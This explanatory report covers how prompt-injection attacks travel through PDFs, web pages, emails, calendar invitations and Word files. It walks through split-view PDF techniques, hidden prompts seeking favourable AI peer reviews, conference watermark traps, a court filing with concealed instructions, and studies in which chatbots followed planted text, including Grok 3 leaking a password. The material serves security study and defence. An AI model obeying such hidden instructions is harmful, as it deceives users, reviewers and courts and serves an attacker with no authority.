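# How prompt-injection attacks adapt to the input formats a chatbot accepts

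## What is prompt injection, and why does the file format matter?

Prompt injection is an attack on language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker places instructions in a model's input, and the model follows them although the attacker has no authority to give any. The input may be a typed message, a web page, an email, a PDF, a photograph or a recording. Chatbots now accept all of these, and software converts each of them differently before the model receives it. Researchers have known about the problem since 2022 and have no complete remedy.

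A small experiment from November 2026 shows why the file format matters. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes two PDF versions of a school algebra quiz. They looked identical, with five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge, but the second also contained hidden text that software could extract, including a sixth problem, an ordinary quadratic equation. Howard gave each file, in a fresh session, to Claude (Anthropic's assistant) and Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge in the first file, and with the second file they also solved the sixth problem correctly.

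Claude noted in its answer sheet that a reader of the page would not see the sixth problem, which it had found only in the PDF's underlying text, and that it had answered the problem so as to leave nothing out. Codex wrote that it was treating notes addressed to an AI as content, not as instructions, and then solved the extra problem anyway. The hidden text also asked for the solver's identity and for something involving a cryptographic signature. Unlike the extra problem, which looked like homework, these requests looked like instructions to a machine, and neither assistant visibly complied with them.

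Howard ran each assistant once on each version, producing four answer sheets, and could not see how either product processed a PDF. That is too little evidence to estimate a failure rate, but the experiment does show that text the user never saw changed both assistants' work.

### What counts as prompt injection

Some notation makes the definitions exact. A chatbot's answer *y* depends on the model *M* and on three inputs: the system policy *S*, meaning the standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot; the user's question *Q*; and the document *D* that the user wants help with. If an attacker has made an addition *A* to the document, then

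*y* = *M*(*S*, *Q*, *D* + *A*)

The plus sign means only that *A* is delivered with *D*. *A* could be a sentence in a paragraph, a comment in the margin or a patch of pixels.

In **indirect prompt injection**, a third party writes *A* and puts instructions in it. The user uploads the file in good faith and so delivers the attack against themselves. In **direct prompt injection**, the user is the attacker and types the instructions into *Q*, usually to override *S*. For example, a visitor might try to make a shop's customer-service bot reveal its configuration. File formats matter mostly for indirect injection, because a direct attacker has no user to hide the instructions from.

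People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which tries to make a model produce something that its safety training forbids, such as directions for building a weapon. Prompt injection is defined by the lack of authority of the person giving the instruction, whatever the output. The two can overlap, since a file can carry a jailbreak. The 2025 edition of a widely used list of risks from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, while Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", keeps them apart. Separating them is useful in practice because an injected instruction often asks for something harmless in itself, such as recommending a website or solving an equation. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little against a request that is harmful only because of who made it.

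In **content substitution**, *A* changes the facts that the model reads so that they differ from the facts the user sees. A contract might display one price on the page and store another in its underlying text. The model then does what the user asked but gets the price wrong. Because the attack contains no command, a filter that looks for suspicious instructions won't detect it.

Howard's sixth problem is a borderline case, since one could say that the assistants simply did their job on a document that contained six problems. Howard replies that the user authorised an answer sheet for the quiz but had not agreed to treat every string that software could extract from the file as a new instruction. That seems right, if only because the user would have described the assignment as five problems and a challenge. The example does show that an injected instruction can look very little like an attack.

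### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are fragments of words or numbers representing pieces of an image or a sound. The system policy, the question and the document all go into that sequence. Developers put markers between the parts and train their models to give the policy and the user more weight than the document. This training produces a tendency, sometimes a strong one, but does not guarantee the behavior, because the same network processes every token and any token can influence what the model writes next.

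Databases faced a similar problem and largely solved it. A program that looks up a customer by name can send the database the command and the name separately, in what programmers call a parameterised query. The database will then never execute the name as a command, whatever characters it contains. Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, reports that OWASP makes this comparison in its current guidance and finds no clean equivalent for language models. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the OWASP researcher Ariel Fogel, speaking at a London security conference in June 2026, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI.

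Users often want a chatbot to follow instructions in a document, such as when they ask it to fill in a form according to the notes on its second page or to answer the questions in a quiz. A defense against prompt injection therefore can't simply forbid the model from following anything it finds in a document. Which instructions count depends on what the user asked and on what the user believes the document contains, and the model has no direct access to that belief.

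Lian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-in-Content Attacks*, tested prompt injection on seven chatbot services by uploading Word documents through the normal web interface and asking for something routine, such as a summary. Each document contained one instruction in plain language, with no technical disguise. The instructions were meant to change what the model said in one of four ways: by making it refuse the task, replace its answer with an unrelated sentence, send the user to a website, or disparage the document.

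| Service (2025) | Injected instructions followed, out of four aims |
|---|---|
| Grok 3, DeepSeek R1, Kimi | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 (website, disparagement) |
| Perplexity | 1 (disparagement) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, ChatGPT 4o | 0 |

In another test, Grok 3 put a password the user had typed earlier in the conversation into a web link. Opening the link would have sent the password to the site's owner.

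Lian and colleagues trace these results to the way services join policy, question and document into one prompt without isolating the sources. This convincingly explains why the attack is possible, but it explains the differences between services less well. The researchers could not see how any of the seven services assembled its prompts, and the two that resisted every attack presumably also had to give the model the document. Better training or additional filters more likely explain their success. The table also gives each service only one pass or fail per aim, although Kimi's responses varied across identical tests, and the 2025 models tested have since been overtaken. The study supports the modest claim that, without a boundary between sources, resistance depends on each vendor's training and safeguards, which in 2025 ranged from good to nearly absent.

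### From the uploaded file to the model

So far the notation has treated the document as if the model received it directly. It doesn't. An **ingestion pipeline**, the software that turns an uploaded file into something a model can process, stands in between. If *R* is the conversion that this software performs, the formula becomes

*y* = *M*(*S*, *Q*, *R*(*D* + *A*))

The user views the file in a PDF viewer, email program or media player and never sees *R*(*D* + *A*). These programs convert the file differently from the chatbot's pipeline, so the two results may differ. An attacker who wants to stay hidden needs an addition that survives the pipeline's conversion but goes unnoticed in the user's viewer.

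Suppose a user receives a PDF report from a supplier, opens it, and then asks a chatbot to summarise it. The user knows only what the viewer displays when it draws the pages with their fonts, colours and layers. The chatbot application can process the uploaded file in several ways. It may use **text extraction**, which reads the characters stored in the file, not the page as displayed. It may use **rendering**, which draws the pages as pictures, and pass these to an image encoder, a neural network that turns a picture into numerical representations that the language model can use alongside text. Or it may run **OCR** (optical character recognition) on the pictures to turn them back into characters. Some systems combine these methods. Vivian (2026) points out in *AI 黑魔法（10）* ("AI Black Magic"), a Chinese-language blog post, that an application may send the model the original image, the recognised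 text, the file name and the metadata together. When these disagree, some part of the system has to determine which version to use, and the user usually can't tell which one it was.

The pipeline then combines its output with the system policy and the question, and the model writes an answer. If the application only shows that answer to the user, the damage is limited to misleading text, but if it passes the answer to a tool that sends email or changes records, an injected sentence can trigger those actions.

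Sound is handled similarly. Either speech-recognition software transcribes the recording and the model receives the transcript as text, or an audio encoder converts the recording directly into numerical representations.

| Route | What the model receives | Where the user's view and the model's view can part |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | Stored characters, without colour or position | The file can store text that the page does not show |
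| Rendering and image encoder | A numerical representation of a picture | Software may shrink, crop or compress the picture first; the encoder may pick up faint text that a person overlooks |
| OCR | Characters recognised in a picture | Faint lettering comes out as ordinary text; the software can misread characters |
| Speech recognition | A transcript | The transcript can contain words that a listener missed or misheard |
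| Audio encoder | A numerical representation of sound | The encoder may respond to features that a listener does not hear as speech |

The same injected text can therefore reach the model by one route but not by another. If text exists only in a PDF's character store, the model receives it when the application extracts the text, but not when the application renders the page as an image and discards the rest. Plain text extraction misses lettering inside a photograph, but OCR or an image encoder may pick it up. This is the main reason the file format matters. It also makes the format's name a poor guide to the risk, because two chatbots that both accept PDFs may give their models quite different content.

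Eric (2026), in *多模態注入* ("Multimodal Injection"), a developer's post in Chinese, describes two boundaries along this path. The first determines whether content gets through the parser or encoder to the model, and the second determines what the model's output can trigger. Eric argues that a file extension determines neither, because PNG, WAV and PDF are data formats, not mechanisms for granting authority.

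The model's own behaviour lies between those two boundaries. In August 2026, Eric ran a small experiment to test whether an instruction that reaches a model also steers it. He asked Gemma 4, running on a local machine, to summarise a poster for an invented event, and included a note with a fake secret in each request. Five runs used a clean poster. The attacker's instruction appeared in the accompanying text in five more, clearly on the poster in another five, and in faint but legible lettering on the poster in the last five. Gemma repeated a public code from the poster in all twenty runs, so the image had reached it, but it never followed the injected instruction or disclosed the secret.

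Without the public code, the attack's failure could have meant that the upload was broken. Without the text-only runs, a reader might have concluded that images are a safer channel than text, when this instruction failed in both. Eric acknowledges that the model may not have read the faint lettering lower down, since the code stood near the top of the poster, and that five runs of one instruction on one model are little evidence about image attacks in general. The design is still a useful standard for reading other studies, because an attack success rate of zero means little unless we know whether the instruction got through *R*.

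### From typed commands to pictures

Research on prompt injection began with text and expanded as chatbots accepted more formats. In November 2022, Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro published one of the first systematic studies, on OpenAI's GPT-3. They distinguished between attacks that aim to divert the model from its task and attacks that aim to make it reveal its own prompt. In both cases, the attacker wrote directly into the model's input, and the result was text produced by the model.

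Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced indirect prompt injection in February 2023 in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. In this kind of attack, the attacker needs access only to something the chatbot will read, not to the chatbot itself. Their targets included Bing's chat assistant, which then ran on GPT-4 and could read the web page open in the user's browser. Text on that page could steer what the assistant told the user.

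Attacks through images and sound followed within months. In July 2023, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues added small, calculated changes to pictures and recordings to attack two open research models, LLaVA and PandaGPT. According to Eric's summary, the changes made the models produce outputs chosen by the attacker and steered the conversation that followed. In October, soon after OpenAI enabled ChatGPT to read images, Riley Goodside, an engineer known for such experiments, demonstrated a far simpler attack. He uploaded a picture that looked blank to a person but contained text. Vivian recounts that the model followed the text and announced a sale at the cosmetics chain Sephora. This was direct injection, since Goodside had made and uploaded the picture himself, but a stranger could have sent a user the same picture, and the user would have seen only a white rectangle.

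### The current OWASP definition

OWASP, a nonprofit, again ranks prompt injection first in the latest edition of its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications, released on August 3 (OWASP, 2026). Its guidance has no legal force, but many companies and auditors use it as a baseline. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) defines prompt injection as input from a legitimate user or a malicious actor that alters the model's behaviour in ways the application's developer did not intend.

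This definition is broader than one based on authority because it also covers a user who accidentally makes a model misbehave. It also covers many input formats. According to Respan's summary, the input need not come from a user, be readable by a human or be visible in the interface. It can arrive through an image, an audio track, a tool's output or the model's stored memory, and Eric's account of the definition adds video. The 2026 edition also added cross-modal attacks, in which attackers hide instructions in an image or audio file. OWASP put these under the existing entry instead of creating a new one, which makes technical sense because they exploit the same weakness in the model by a different route.

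Prompt injection's first place in the ranking calls for some caution. Respan explains that the community's vote counted for three quarters of the result and a collection of real incidents for one quarter. By incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP says this is because teams fight the attack hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if successful attacks were rare or if victims seldom noticed them. Few users are able to report an attack that works by showing them one thing and the model another.

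## How can a PDF show a person one thing and a model another?

A PDF stores the appearance of a page separately from the text that software can extract from it, and the format doesn't require the two to match. Adobe developed PDF so that a document would look the same on every screen and printer, so a page consists mostly of instructions for picking a font, moving to a point and painting shapes there.

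These instructions represent text as code numbers, each of which selects a shape, or glyph, from a font. A viewer can draw an R without identifying it as that letter. A program that searches or copies the text has to identify each character, so it looks up the code in a separate table of standard characters. If the file has no such table, the program tries to infer the characters from the glyph names or the raw codes.

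The separation between what a PDF displays and the text software reads from it has good uses. Many fonts number their glyphs in their own way, so without a table matching those numbers to characters, searches would miss visible words and copied sentences would paste as gibberish. Authors can also attach replacement text to a passage, so that a screen reader pronounces an ornamental initial as a letter. Invisible text is often there for convenience, as in a searchable scan, where a hidden layer of recognised words behind the page image lets people search it.

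Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, don't treat the difference between a PDF's displayed and extracted text as a defect of the format. The PDF standard, ISO 32000, lets viewers and extraction programs work from different parts of a file and never required their results to agree. For most of the format's history, a mismatch usually caused nothing worse than garbled text when someone copied and pasted, although Markwood and colleagues used altered fonts in 2017 to mask the contents of PDFs from online services. A mismatch is riskier with a chatbot because its ingestion pipeline may pass the extracted text straight to the model.

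### Four kinds of mismatch

In June 2026, Liu and Ming of Tulane University published a catalogue of 25 ways a PDF can look normal but give software different text. They call such a file a split-view PDF and sort the mismatches into four families.

In three of the 25, **declared text overrides the visible text**. The page displays one word, but a declaration elsewhere in the file gives software a different word for the same spot. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person sees "SAFE" and the software extracts "FRAUD". The features that serve search and accessibility are working as designed here, but the declaration is false.

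**Hidden text** accounts for eleven more. The file contains words that a person won't notice, for example because they match the background or lie beyond the page's edge. Many extraction programs still collect these words because they don't check whether a viewer would display them.

Three mismatches involve **reading order**. Each text fragment in a PDF has its own coordinates, so the file can store the fragments in any order. Suppose a page has two columns and a person reads across the rows as A, B, C, D, E, F. If the file stores the left column first, a program that follows the stored order returns A, C, E, B, D, F. In a table of names and payments, this could match a payment to the wrong name.

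The remaining eight involve **font decoding**. The file lacks some of the information that software needs to turn glyphs back into letters. Viewers still draw the right shapes, but extraction programs have to guess the letters, and their results can differ. One test page displayed "ABC", but some programs extracted "CAB". Other test pages displayed ordinary Latin letters that some programs extracted as Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters.

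Only one of the four families relies on hidden text, so a filter that looks for invisible passages will miss the other three. This matters because hidden text is what most people picture when they hear of a booby-trapped PDF. The families aren't equally useful to an attacker, though. Reading-order and font-decoding mismatches mostly scramble or corrupt what is already on the page, whereas hidden text and false declarations can supply whole sentences of the attacker's choosing.

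### Testing the 25 mismatches

Liu and Ming had a language model use a machine-readable version of the PDF standard to propose places where two programs might reasonably interpret the same file differently. To test these hypotheses, they built 532 groups of test files and ran them through open-source PDF programs. The programs disagreed about the image or the text in 154 groups, including 72 in which they disagreed about the text. The researchers then merged cases with the same cause and kept only those in which the page looked stable and the extracted text differed from it. They found no close counterpart in earlier attack research for 14 of the 25 remaining cases.

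They also defined two requirements for a trustworthy pipeline, soundness and completeness. Let *V*(*D*) be the claims that a person can see in a document *D*, and let *X*ₑ(*D*) be the claims in the text that an extraction program *e* produces. A claim is material if adding, removing or contradicting it would change the correct summary or answer. Extraction is *sound* if *X*ₑ(*D*) contains no material claim that is missing from *V*(*D*) or contradicts it. It is *complete* if it omits nothing from *V*(*D*) that would change the result of the user's task. In the earlier notation, *e* is part of the conversion *R*, so a split-view PDF makes *R* unsound or incomplete before the model reads the text.

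The researchers first tested PDF software without language models. They ran 25 one-page files, each with a different mismatch, through 16 PDF processing stacks, which are programs or chains of programs that turn a PDF into a picture, text or both. Every mismatch appeared in at least one stack. Ten stacks could both display a file and extract its text, and none produced matching results for all 25 files. The extracted text differed from the display on 9 files in Adobe Acrobat and on 22 in Pdfium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser. The other six stacks, which produce text for AI applications, each passed on between 10 and 20 of the mismatches. Some low counts were partly due to programs returning an error or no text for the harder files.

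In the second round, Liu and Ming sent realistic one-page documents to seven commercial services, using models available in March 2026. They used each vendor's API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to a model. Some requests asked for a short summary of a news story. Others asked a factual question, such as what code a form contained, when the code in the extracted text was a few characters longer than the one visible on the page.

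The planted strings were false claims. No document told a model to ignore its user or carry out a task, and the users' requests were innocuous. In this report's terms, the attack was content substitution, since it only made the models read and repeat something false. Liu and Ming note that the same mismatches could carry instructions, but they leave open whether a model would follow them.

A service counted as exposed to a mismatch if it repeated the false claim or answer in at least one of ten attempts. Each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25 mismatches. The one-in-ten threshold is lenient, but the results barely depend on it. With summaries and questions counted separately, 169 combinations of mismatch and service succeeded at least once, and 161 of those succeeded at least eight times out of ten. The researchers also checked every successful summary by hand and excluded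 responses that only warned about hidden text.

In control runs, the researchers removed the mismatch from each document but kept the visible page and the request the same. They ran control versions of 36 combinations of mismatch and task five times on each of seven services, and none of the 1,260 runs produced the false claim or answer. The mismatch therefore caused the false statements, and the models weren't inventing them or misreading the page.

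The figures of 12 to 21 are counts of the mismatches that can get through, tested with files the researchers built for the purpose. They are not error rates and don't show how many ordinary PDFs mislead a chatbot. A service exposed to 12 mismatches also isn't necessarily safer than one exposed to 21, because an attacker needs only one.

### Is the pipeline or the model responsible?

Liu and Ming tested the same documents through each vendor's API and its web chat, the website where people talk to the chatbot directly.

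| Model (2026) | Exposed mismatches through the API, out of 25 | Through web chat, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.6 and Qwen | 17 each | 13 or 14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 |

Gemini's results differed most between the API and web chat. Of the 25 kinds of file tested, 12 led Gemini to repeat false text through the API, ten of them using hidden text, but none did through web chat. The website probably turned short documents into pictures of their pages, so text that wasn't on the page never reached the model. This protection disappeared when the researchers made the document long enough. Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeated false text from more kinds of file through web chat (19) than through the API (15), which suggests that Anthropic's website passed on some extracted text that its API did not.

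Liu and Ming conclude that exposure depends mainly on the pipeline, not the model. Several other results support this conclusion. Most combinations of mismatch and service either failed every time or succeeded nearly every time, as one would expect if fixed software either let the text through or dropped it. All three reading-order files worked against Qwen-Long, the version of Qwen behind the API, which suggests that its software passes text to the model in stored order. Changing the cloud host or the model version sometimes altered the exposure, but not always.

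The researchers also examined Ollama and LM Studio, two desktop applications that run models on the user's own computer, where they could inspect the text that reached the model. They found false text from 16 of the mismatches in Ollama and 17 in LM Studio. Both applications resisted two of the false declarations only because their extraction software ignores replacement text, an accessibility feature meant for screen readers.

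The comparison is imperfect because the researchers ran the web tests by hand, a web product may add its own standing instructions, and the Qwen row compares two different models. These problems wouldn't easily explain a fall from 12 to 0, however, and the conclusion seems right for false claims. A model that receives only the extracted text can't compare it with the page, and nothing in the text marks an ordinary-looking sentence as suspect. A better model therefore won't close the gap by itself. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released newer models since these tests, but the figures for those models would depend on whether and how the companies have changed the software that processes a PDF before the model receives it.

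Commands are different because a model can read an instruction without following it. Most documented uses of split-view PDFs outside the laboratory have involved commands, and nearly all have used the simplest technique, text that a person can't see.

### Hidden prompts in papers under peer review

Some researchers who are asked to review a paper for a journal or conference now hand the PDF to a chatbot and submit its output, and some authors have tried to exploit this. In July 2025 Nikkei Asia reported that manuscripts on arXiv, a public repository of research papers, contained hidden instructions asking AI readers for a favourable review. *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the report, which said that most of the papers were in computer science and that the instructions were in white or extremely small text. Schneier considered this an obvious extension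 of a trick already used in CVs to fool software that sorts job applications.

*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such manuscripts, with prompts ranging from a bare request for praise to a detailed evaluation framework. The true number was probably higher, since authors could add the text for the review and delete it before posting the paper. Those who left it in were exposed through arXiv. Conferences receive only the finished PDF, while arXiv encourages authors to upload the source files used to make it, as *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (Blog of the APA, 2025) explains. Anyone can download those files and read the hidden text.

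Some authors said their hidden prompts were a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because the prompts consistently served the authors' own interests. A trap only needs to make the chatbot leave some harmless sign in the review, and doesn't need to ask for praise. Some authors did have a real grievance, according to the Blog of the APA, and began hiding prompts after receiving reviews they believed a chatbot had written.

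The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) made the same distinction as Lin in a July 2025 statement. ICML's *Publication Ethics* treats a hidden prompt as scientific misconduct if it is meant to obtain a favourable review, but accepts hidden prompts that detect AI use. The conference had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models, but held that this did not excuse authors who tried to influence those models. It compared them to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't allowed to take one. The organisers found a handful of prompts seeking favourable reviews in accepted papers. They let the papers stand because the meeting was about a week away, but reported the authors to the conference's oversight committee and board. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, classed hidden instructions to language models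 as research misconduct in its 2026 policy.

ICML itself then used the technique. For its 2026 meeting, it allowed some reviewers limited AI help and others none. Nobody who strongly preferred the permissive rule had to accept the strict one. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, telling any language model to include two particular phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, which gives about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer was very unlikely to write the right pair by chance. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review in the whole strict group at 0.0001, and a person checked every flagged case.

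The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. Of these, 398 were reviewing in connection with papers of their own, and the conference rejected those 497 papers. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most leading models had followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the measure was easy to evade and was publicly known for almost the entire review period. The 1% is therefore a minimum, and consists largely of reviews by people who pasted in a chatbot's text without editing it.

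This was indirect prompt injection, even if the motive was good. It is the largest published demonstration that hidden text in a PDF can change commercial chatbots' responses to real users.

NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also hid prompts in the papers it sent out for review in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, wrote on LinkedIn that a trap that presumes bad faith damages the trust reviewing depends on, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which revealed some of the prompts. At first he assumed that the authors had planted them, and he rejected the paper. He withdrew his objection to the paper only after he found a prompt in a second one and read that others had found them too.

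Auer's mistake shows a practical problem with the method. To a reviewer who finds it, an organiser's hidden prompt looks much like an author's misconduct, and an innocent author may be penalised. When reviewers asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise individual papers, but those who never ask don't get that instruction. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reported "overwhelming support" for it among researchers and defended hidden prompts as a workable measure.

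### IntraGuard

Ma, Su and colleagues (2026), in *IntraGuard*, turned the organisers' trick into a general system, which they presented at a security conference in November. It targets reviewers who hand the whole job to a chatbot. As evidence of the problem, they cite Pangram's estimate that 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026 were entirely AI-written. That figure isn't comparable with ICML's 1%, because ICML used a different method and counted only reviewers who had promised not to use AI.

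IntraGuard hides text in a manuscript, where extraction software can read it but a person viewing the page can't. The organisers can use this text to try to make the chatbot refuse to write the review or issue a warning. Alternatively, they can try to make it include certain phrases that later reveal its involvement.

The researchers tested this from January to March 2026 on the websites of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Doubao, Kimi, Qwen Chat and SuperGrok. They tested two of the chatbots with two models each, for a total of seven settings. The 120 papers came from 12 journals and conferences, in fields from security to psychology. On average, the best of IntraGuard's three ways of adding text prevented a review in 76% of cases and produced the marker phrases in 84%, but results varied widely. The same method achieved only 40% and 42% on ChatGPT with GPT-5.2, but 100% for both aims with one of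 the two Qwen Chat models.

Honest reviewers should notice almost no difference. The protected papers looked identical to the originals in six PDF readers and browsers, although the best method slightly disrupted copying text from the page. False accusations are a greater worry. Ma and colleagues searched 90,034 reviews from ICLR 2026 for their pairs of marker phrases. Both phrases in the shortest pair appeared in 0.05% of the reviews, or about 45. The rate was 0.01% for a slightly longer pair and 0.00% for the two longest pairs. A conference that used short, common phrases without further checks could accuse dozens of innocent people.

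IntraGuard fails against a chatbot that reads PDF pages purely as images, because the added text isn't in the image. Ma and colleagues name Gemini as an example, which fits the zero that Liu and Ming recorded for short documents on Gemini's website. Reviewers' countermeasures also had some success in a smaller test on Doubao with 12 papers. Each of IntraGuard's three methods failed completely against one kind of file cleaning, rewording the review removed most of the marker phrases, and a gradual series of requests defeated every version. Ma and colleagues reply that few reviewers outside computer science would know how to do this, and that people who want to save effort won't take the trouble. ICML's experience gives that some support, since hundreds of machine-learning researchers took no effective precautions against a publicly known measure.

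Better-defended chatbots are a more lasting problem for these attacks. When ChatGPT moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, the average success rate across all seven methods in the study, including four older ones, fell from 39% to 19% for preventing a review and from 57% to 39% for the marker phrases. Ma and colleagues read the chatbot's responses and attribute the decline to GPT-5.2 flagging the added text as malicious. The change of model seems to have mattered a good deal here, unlike in the split-view study, as one would expect when the added text is a command.

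Ma and colleagues also argue that vendors shouldn't eliminate indirect prompt injection indiscriminately, because it has protective uses. This is hard to accept, since a chatbot can't reliably tell a conference's hidden instruction from a fraudster's. A vendor that allowed one would also allow the other. Conferences would do better to treat the method as temporary.

### A hidden instruction in a court filing

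In August 2026 a judge in Connecticut penalised Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in a lawsuit against the New York Bariatric Group, for hiding instructions to AI systems in court documents. His July 24 motion contained tiny white text on a white background that told any AI model reviewing the document to agree with the filing and work towards reversing a clerk's earlier decision against him. Brendan Palfreyman, the lawyer who drew attention to the case, believes it is the first of its kind that an American court has caught. He gives the chronology in *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), published by his law firm, Harris Beach Murtha.

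Judge Walter Spader discovered the hidden text without software. While going through the file on paper, he noticed odd stretches of white space in two of Elliott's filings and looked more closely. Koebler (2026) reports in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing* that he and his colleagues at the news site 404 Media downloaded the documents from the court's website and found the hidden text themselves.

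On July 31 the court ordered Elliott to explain himself and warned him about concealed text. He then hid more messages in later filings, including one on the morning of the hearing in which he said he hoped the reader couldn't see it. He told the judge that the original instruction was a citizen's audit of whether the court was using AI to read his filings, and that the later messages were a joke. The judge didn't find this credible.

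Spader's court doesn't use AI to review filings, so the instruction had no effect on any ruling, but he wrote that "the wrong lies in the attempt" (quoted in Berman, 2026, *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection*). He compared the hidden text to a private communication with the judge, which is improper because the other side can't see it and respond. Connecticut's new court rule on AI requires people to verify what an AI tool produces but doesn't mention tampering with its input, so Spader relied on the duty of candour and the court's inherent authority over its own proceedings. He allowed Elliott to continue the case on paper but withdrew his permission to file electronically, which the attack requires.

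Palfreyman points out that lawyers now routinely run their opponents' documents through AI tools, so the defendant's lawyers could also have received a slanted summary without knowing why. In a 2025 post quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel had warned that courts faced the same danger because an assistant that summarises a brief reads the full text layer, not only the visible text. OCR would miss white-on-white text, although Palfreyman writes otherwise, because it works from a picture of the page, where white letters can't be distinguished from a white background. Whether Elliott's instruction would have reached an AI tool therefore depended on how that tool read PDFs.

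Spader had no American precedent to follow, so he cited a Brazilian labour court decision, which he had translated with Google's Gemini. Lawyers in that case had hidden text in a filing to make the court's AI examine it only superficially. Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* reports that the court did use an AI system, which flagged the hidden text, and that the lawyers were fined about $16,000.

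## How do emails, web pages, office files and plain text carry hidden instructions?

Like PDFs, web pages, emails and Word documents contain material that the usual viewer doesn't display. Even a plain text message can contain invisible characters. Nearly all of this hidden material has an ordinary purpose.

| Format | What software can read but the user may not see | Ordinary purpose |
|---|---|---|
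| Web page | Comments, text that the styling hides, image descriptions, metadata | Developers' notes, menus that open on a click, screen readers, search engines |
| Email | The same, plus older messages quoted below the new one | Layout, and a record of the conversation |
| Calendar invitation | A description that appears only when someone opens the entry | Details of the meeting |
| Office file | Comments, tracked deletions, hidden text, speaker notes, hidden sheets, author and title fields | Editing, presenting and filing |
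| Plain text | Characters that fonts don't draw | Some emojis and writing systems need them |

Whether hidden instructions reach the model depends on how the application processes the content. An application that passes on a web page's raw source code includes everything. One that first converts the code to text will usually drop the comments but may keep a paragraph that the styling hides. One that takes a screenshot keeps roughly what a person could see.

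### Web pages

In March 2026 Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a survey of injected instructions on live websites. Its most elaborate example was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. The page's makers hid these in different ways, so that one might get through if a filter caught the others. A script assembled some of the text only after the page had loaded, so a scanner inspecting the original source code would have missed it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had fooled a working ad checker.

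Most pages were much simpler, and three quarters contained only one injected prompt. The most common method, at 37.8%, was to leave the instruction in plain view, for example in a footer that few visitors read. Just under a fifth of the instructions were in the attributes of page elements, which hold settings and descriptions, and 17% were in text that the page's styling hid. A defence that only strips out hidden text would miss more than a third of the instructions Unit 42 found.

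### Emails and calendar invitations

Most emails use the same code as web pages, so text can be hidden in them in the same way. ReversingLabs, a software security company, describes a test in which researchers at Forcepoint sent an AI summariser an email containing invisible instructions to report the hidden text and ignore the real message. The recipient could see 537 of the 1,009 characters that went to the model. People also seldom scroll through the old messages quoted under a reply, but an assistant may well receive the whole thread.

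An attacker who uses email doesn't have to wait for someone to upload a file to a chatbot, because an assistant connected to a mailbox can read whatever arrives there. Google (2025) named calendar invitations alongside emails and documents as carriers of such attacks, and an invitation may require even less action from the target. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* shows one that appeared in the recipient's calendar automatically, before the recipient had accepted it. The message body contained injected instructions presented as the meeting's agenda, which an assistant would read when summarising the invitation.

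### Office files

A modern Word file is a compressed folder of separate parts. One part contains the main text, and others contain the comments, footnotes, headers and properties such as the author's name. Word also lets a writer format a passage as hidden, and it keeps text that was deleted while change tracking was on. Programs that convert Word files to plain text differ in which of this content they include.

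In the Prompt-in-Content study, Lian and colleagues put one ordinary sentence in the middle of each Word document instead of using any of these hiding places. They thought users and filters were less likely to catch it there, though a user who read the document carefully would have found it. They argue that the file type hardly matters, since most services turn an upload into plain text before the model receives it. This is plausible for an instruction in the main text, but it wouldn't hold for one in a comment or a speaker note, which one converter may keep and another discard.

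A good score in the study showed only that a service had resisted four simple instructions, not that it was immune to hidden instructions. ChatGPT 4o ignored all four in 2025, but in early 2026 ChatGPT with GPT-5.2 followed the most effective of IntraGuard's hidden instructions in about 40% of cases. The two tests aren't directly comparable, because IntraGuard used PDFs and its designers had worked hard to make the instructions effective.

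### Invisible characters and misleading fonts

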